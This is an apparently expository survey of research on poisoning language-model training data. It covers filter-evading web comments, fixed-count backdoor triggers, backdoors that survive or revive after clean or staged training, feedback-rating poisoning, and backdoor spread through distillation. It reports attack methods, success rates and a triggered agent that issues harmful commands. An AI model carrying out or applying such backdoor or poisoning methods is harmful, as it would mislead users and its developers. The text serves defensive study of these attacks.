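Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text gets past the software that does this job instead. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced readers' comments in their own copies with planted ones. Then they ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training set:

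1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section.
2. The tool that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. Simple rules about blocked sites, length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages that remained.
4. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a program that scores the quality of writing passed 47.1% of what was left.

Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of all pages, or about one in 750. That is still a larger share than Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

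The last two steps removed about 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed about 93% of similar pages with their original comments. Most pages were therefore removed for reasons unrelated to the poison. The filters score whole pages, so a planted comment is more likely to pass if the rest of the page is well written.

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, where spam protection might block many poisoned comments before a crawler collects them. They also tested only one set of filters, and the major AI companies may use others. Still, the experiment shows that software built to remove bad writing offers little specific protection against poisoned text. People can check text before a developer collects it, as Wikipedia's volunteers do, but a page can change after the check.

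### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must plant more text when a model has more training data. Earlier studies expressed the amount needed as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The 2025 study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

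The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each one contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

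The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest when it was trained on its usual amount of text. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training across sizes, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those examples made up at least 5% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

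### Why more benign text does not raise the price

In the sphere model, every benign point counteracts the attack, so the number of poisoned points an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of benign points. The threshold for backdoors did not grow this way. It was between 100 and 250 poisoned documents at 12 billion training tokens, and 250 were still enough at 260 billion, where proportional growth would have required between about 2,200 and 5,400.

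The likely reason is that a language model learns what tends to follow each kind of context. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence about what should follow the trigger. A model with billions of parameters can also learn one exception without changing much else, whereas the sphere has only one centre to move. SpamBayes had a similar weakness, since thousands of vetted emails could not protect a word that appeared in none of them. A training set can therefore be more than 99.999% benign and still leave the model with no defence against the attacker's chosen trigger.

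Souly and colleagues mention another possible factor. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset some of the dilution by the extra text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share when model size stayed the same.

The poisoned share of the training data matters when the benign data also affect the behaviour under attack. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted varying fractions of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. An attacker who wants to degrade a model's general performance therefore needs more poisoned data as the amount of benign data grows.

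Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the same dependence for an attack with a narrower aim. They told one model to favour a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, while answering ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models tended to pick up the preference. In a test with a different target, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000 (40% in both cases). The benign answers teach the model how to respond to the same kinds of question as the poisoned ones, so the two probably compete directly.

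This attack is also a serious problem for vetting because a poisoned answer can be correct. One example gives "59°" as the Fahrenheit equivalent of 15 degrees Celsius. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, including one that used a language model given an exact description of the attack and another that paraphrased every answer. None reliably stopped the attack, though examining the finished model sometimes revealed a problem. Most of their tests used training sets in which every answer was poisoned, so they provide little evidence of how well a few such answers would work in a large, mostly honest set.

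Anthropic describes the finding of a near-constant number as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a complicated behaviour or for a model much larger than 13 billion parameters. The count also includes only documents that reach the training set. At the rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments through the filters.

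### What later clean training removes

If the web text is poisoned, later training on checked examples might repair the model. Souly and colleagues tested this in experiments smaller than their main one. They planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

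Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Poisoned models were trained on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. The examples did not need to contain the trigger, but the defender had to know what kind of behaviour to correct.

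Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a much less reassuring result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models that operate a computer by writing commands, and poisoned only the pretraining text. The backdoor made the model issue a harmful command when a certain kind of text appeared. The models were then trained on clean data through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

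On the largest model (4 billion parameters), the attack succeeded on 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The model almost never issued the command without the trigger, and it performed as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tests. With a different trigger, the final success rate was only 10.5%.

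The amount of poison explains part of the difference from the earlier study. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as many tokens as the 250 documents contained. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, their attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. The way they wrote the poison also made a large difference. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) similarly suggests that whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how the attacker plants it.

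Hu and colleagues think that clean training can teach a model to use its tools without ever contradicting what it learned about the trigger. That would also explain why Souly and colleagues' corrective examples worked, since they dealt with the planted behaviour directly. (Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that poison survives later training, but its own tests pointed the other way.)

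Larger models kept more of this backdoor. Its final success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Graf and colleagues found the reverse with planted opinions about companies. With 0.1% poisoned data, a model of 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points. For a model of 65 million parameters, the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. These opinions had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may have affected them more directly, though neither study tested this explanation.

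### Poison in more than one stage

A backdoor that seems to have disappeared may still be easy to revive. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned supervised fine-tuning and preference training, separately and together. They tried to make four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answer harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase.

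The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. Corrupting 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training with either of two methods then reduced that rate almost to zero. An operator who tested the model at this point would conclude that the later data had removed the poison.

In the smallest model, however, corrupting 0.5% of the refusals and then 1% of the preference data made the attack succeed nearly every time. When only the preference data was poisoned, a 100% success rate required corrupting 2% of it. With the method that uses a reward model, poisoning 5% of the preference data or poisoning the fine-tuning data had little effect alone, but doing both restored the backdoor.

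Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without erasing it. As in the accumulative attack on image classifiers, an early corruption that does no visible harm makes a later one more effective. A clean test result after one round is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to the next round.

The experiment still does not fully reproduce the iterated game. The attacker chooses the amount of poisoned data for every stage in advance and does not use the model from one stage to decide how to poison the next dataset. At most three stages are poisoned, all within the training of one model.

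### Ratings from users

Many chatbots let users approve or reject an answer, and providers periodically train on these ratings. Unlike a spammer, who writes a message that someone else labels, an attacker here labels an answer that the model wrote. This might seem to limit the attacker to encouraging what the model already tends to write.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that user feedback is enough to introduce false information into a language model. Their simulated attacker uses prompts that make the model produce a chosen falsehood some of the time, then approves the responses that contain it. Of the 2,000 ratings in the training set, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The main model had 7 billion parameters and was trained directly on approvals and rejections.

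One falsehood was that an invented animal was real. The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who watched only that score would not have noticed the attack.

When the model had to answer in its own words, it mostly went back to what it had said before. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. In programming, however, the standard 200 ratings were enough to make the model write code with a particular security flaw in 60% of cases. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact.

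The number of poisoned ratings again seemed to matter more than their share. For false financial news, the model picked the false option 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones. Most ordinary feedback has nothing to do with a particular stock index, so it does little to counteract the poisoned ratings.

The reported effect was much smaller with DPO (11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for free answers), although Hillel and colleagues describe it as comparable. Their tests also used a single round of training on small open models. A commercial provider may limit the number of ratings per account or discard ratings that look coordinated.

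Users can reward harmful answers without planning an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an example from real chat logs in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. A developer who treated all praise as a sign of quality would train the next version to give more such answers.

### From one model to the next

A developer who trains a new model from scratch discards the old weights but may well reuse the old web text. Keeping all data favours the defender of a sphere, but it could favour the attacker who plants a backdoor. Suppose someone gets 50 poisoned documents into each of five yearly collections of web text. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 50 documents were too few for the attack to work, but a model trained on all five collections would be trained on 250, which was enough. The benign text added over those years would not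 weaken the attack.

This is an inference from results on single training runs, and no experiment has followed an attack across several collections. Keeping old data also helps the defender. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier. A developer who discovers a backdoor can search the stored text for the documents that caused it and exclude them from the next training run, which is impossible if only the weights were kept.

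Developers often train a new model, the student, with guidance from an existing one, the teacher, which can also pass on a backdoor. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers this risk when a teacher with a hidden backdoor supervises the student's own attempts. Someone who downloads a teacher from a third party may have no practical way of checking it. In that case, even carefully vetted prompts offer limited protection, because the teacher determines what the student learns from them.

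A full test of the iterated game would need an attacker who poisons the training data for one version, studies the released model and adjusts the poison for the next, over many versions. None of the experiments above does this. Pretraining even one large model is expensive, so a long series is hard to study. Repeated training on feedback is cheaper. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a fixed set of preferences from attacks on live feedback, which other researchers have begun to study.

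The longest series of retraining rounds comes from a study without an attacker, *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026). Small language models carried out 30 tasks a day, mostly simulated online shopping, and were retrained every night for up to a simulated year. A judge chose which of the day's attempts to train them on. Each night's training also included the 150 most recent training examples, so older examples gradually dropped out, as they do when a detector is retrained on a fixed window of data.

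When the model judged its own work, a form of self-filtered retraining, it improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that was never retrained and was given only the user's request and reaction. One version wrongly counted polite remarks about failed purchases as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A more careful version kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of the self-judging models because too few attempts were accepted, although most of those accepted were still good.

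Across 97 two-week runs, a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts predicted a lower final result (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. An attacker who deliberately praised failures would give the judge the same signal, but Kongsilp did not test such an attack.
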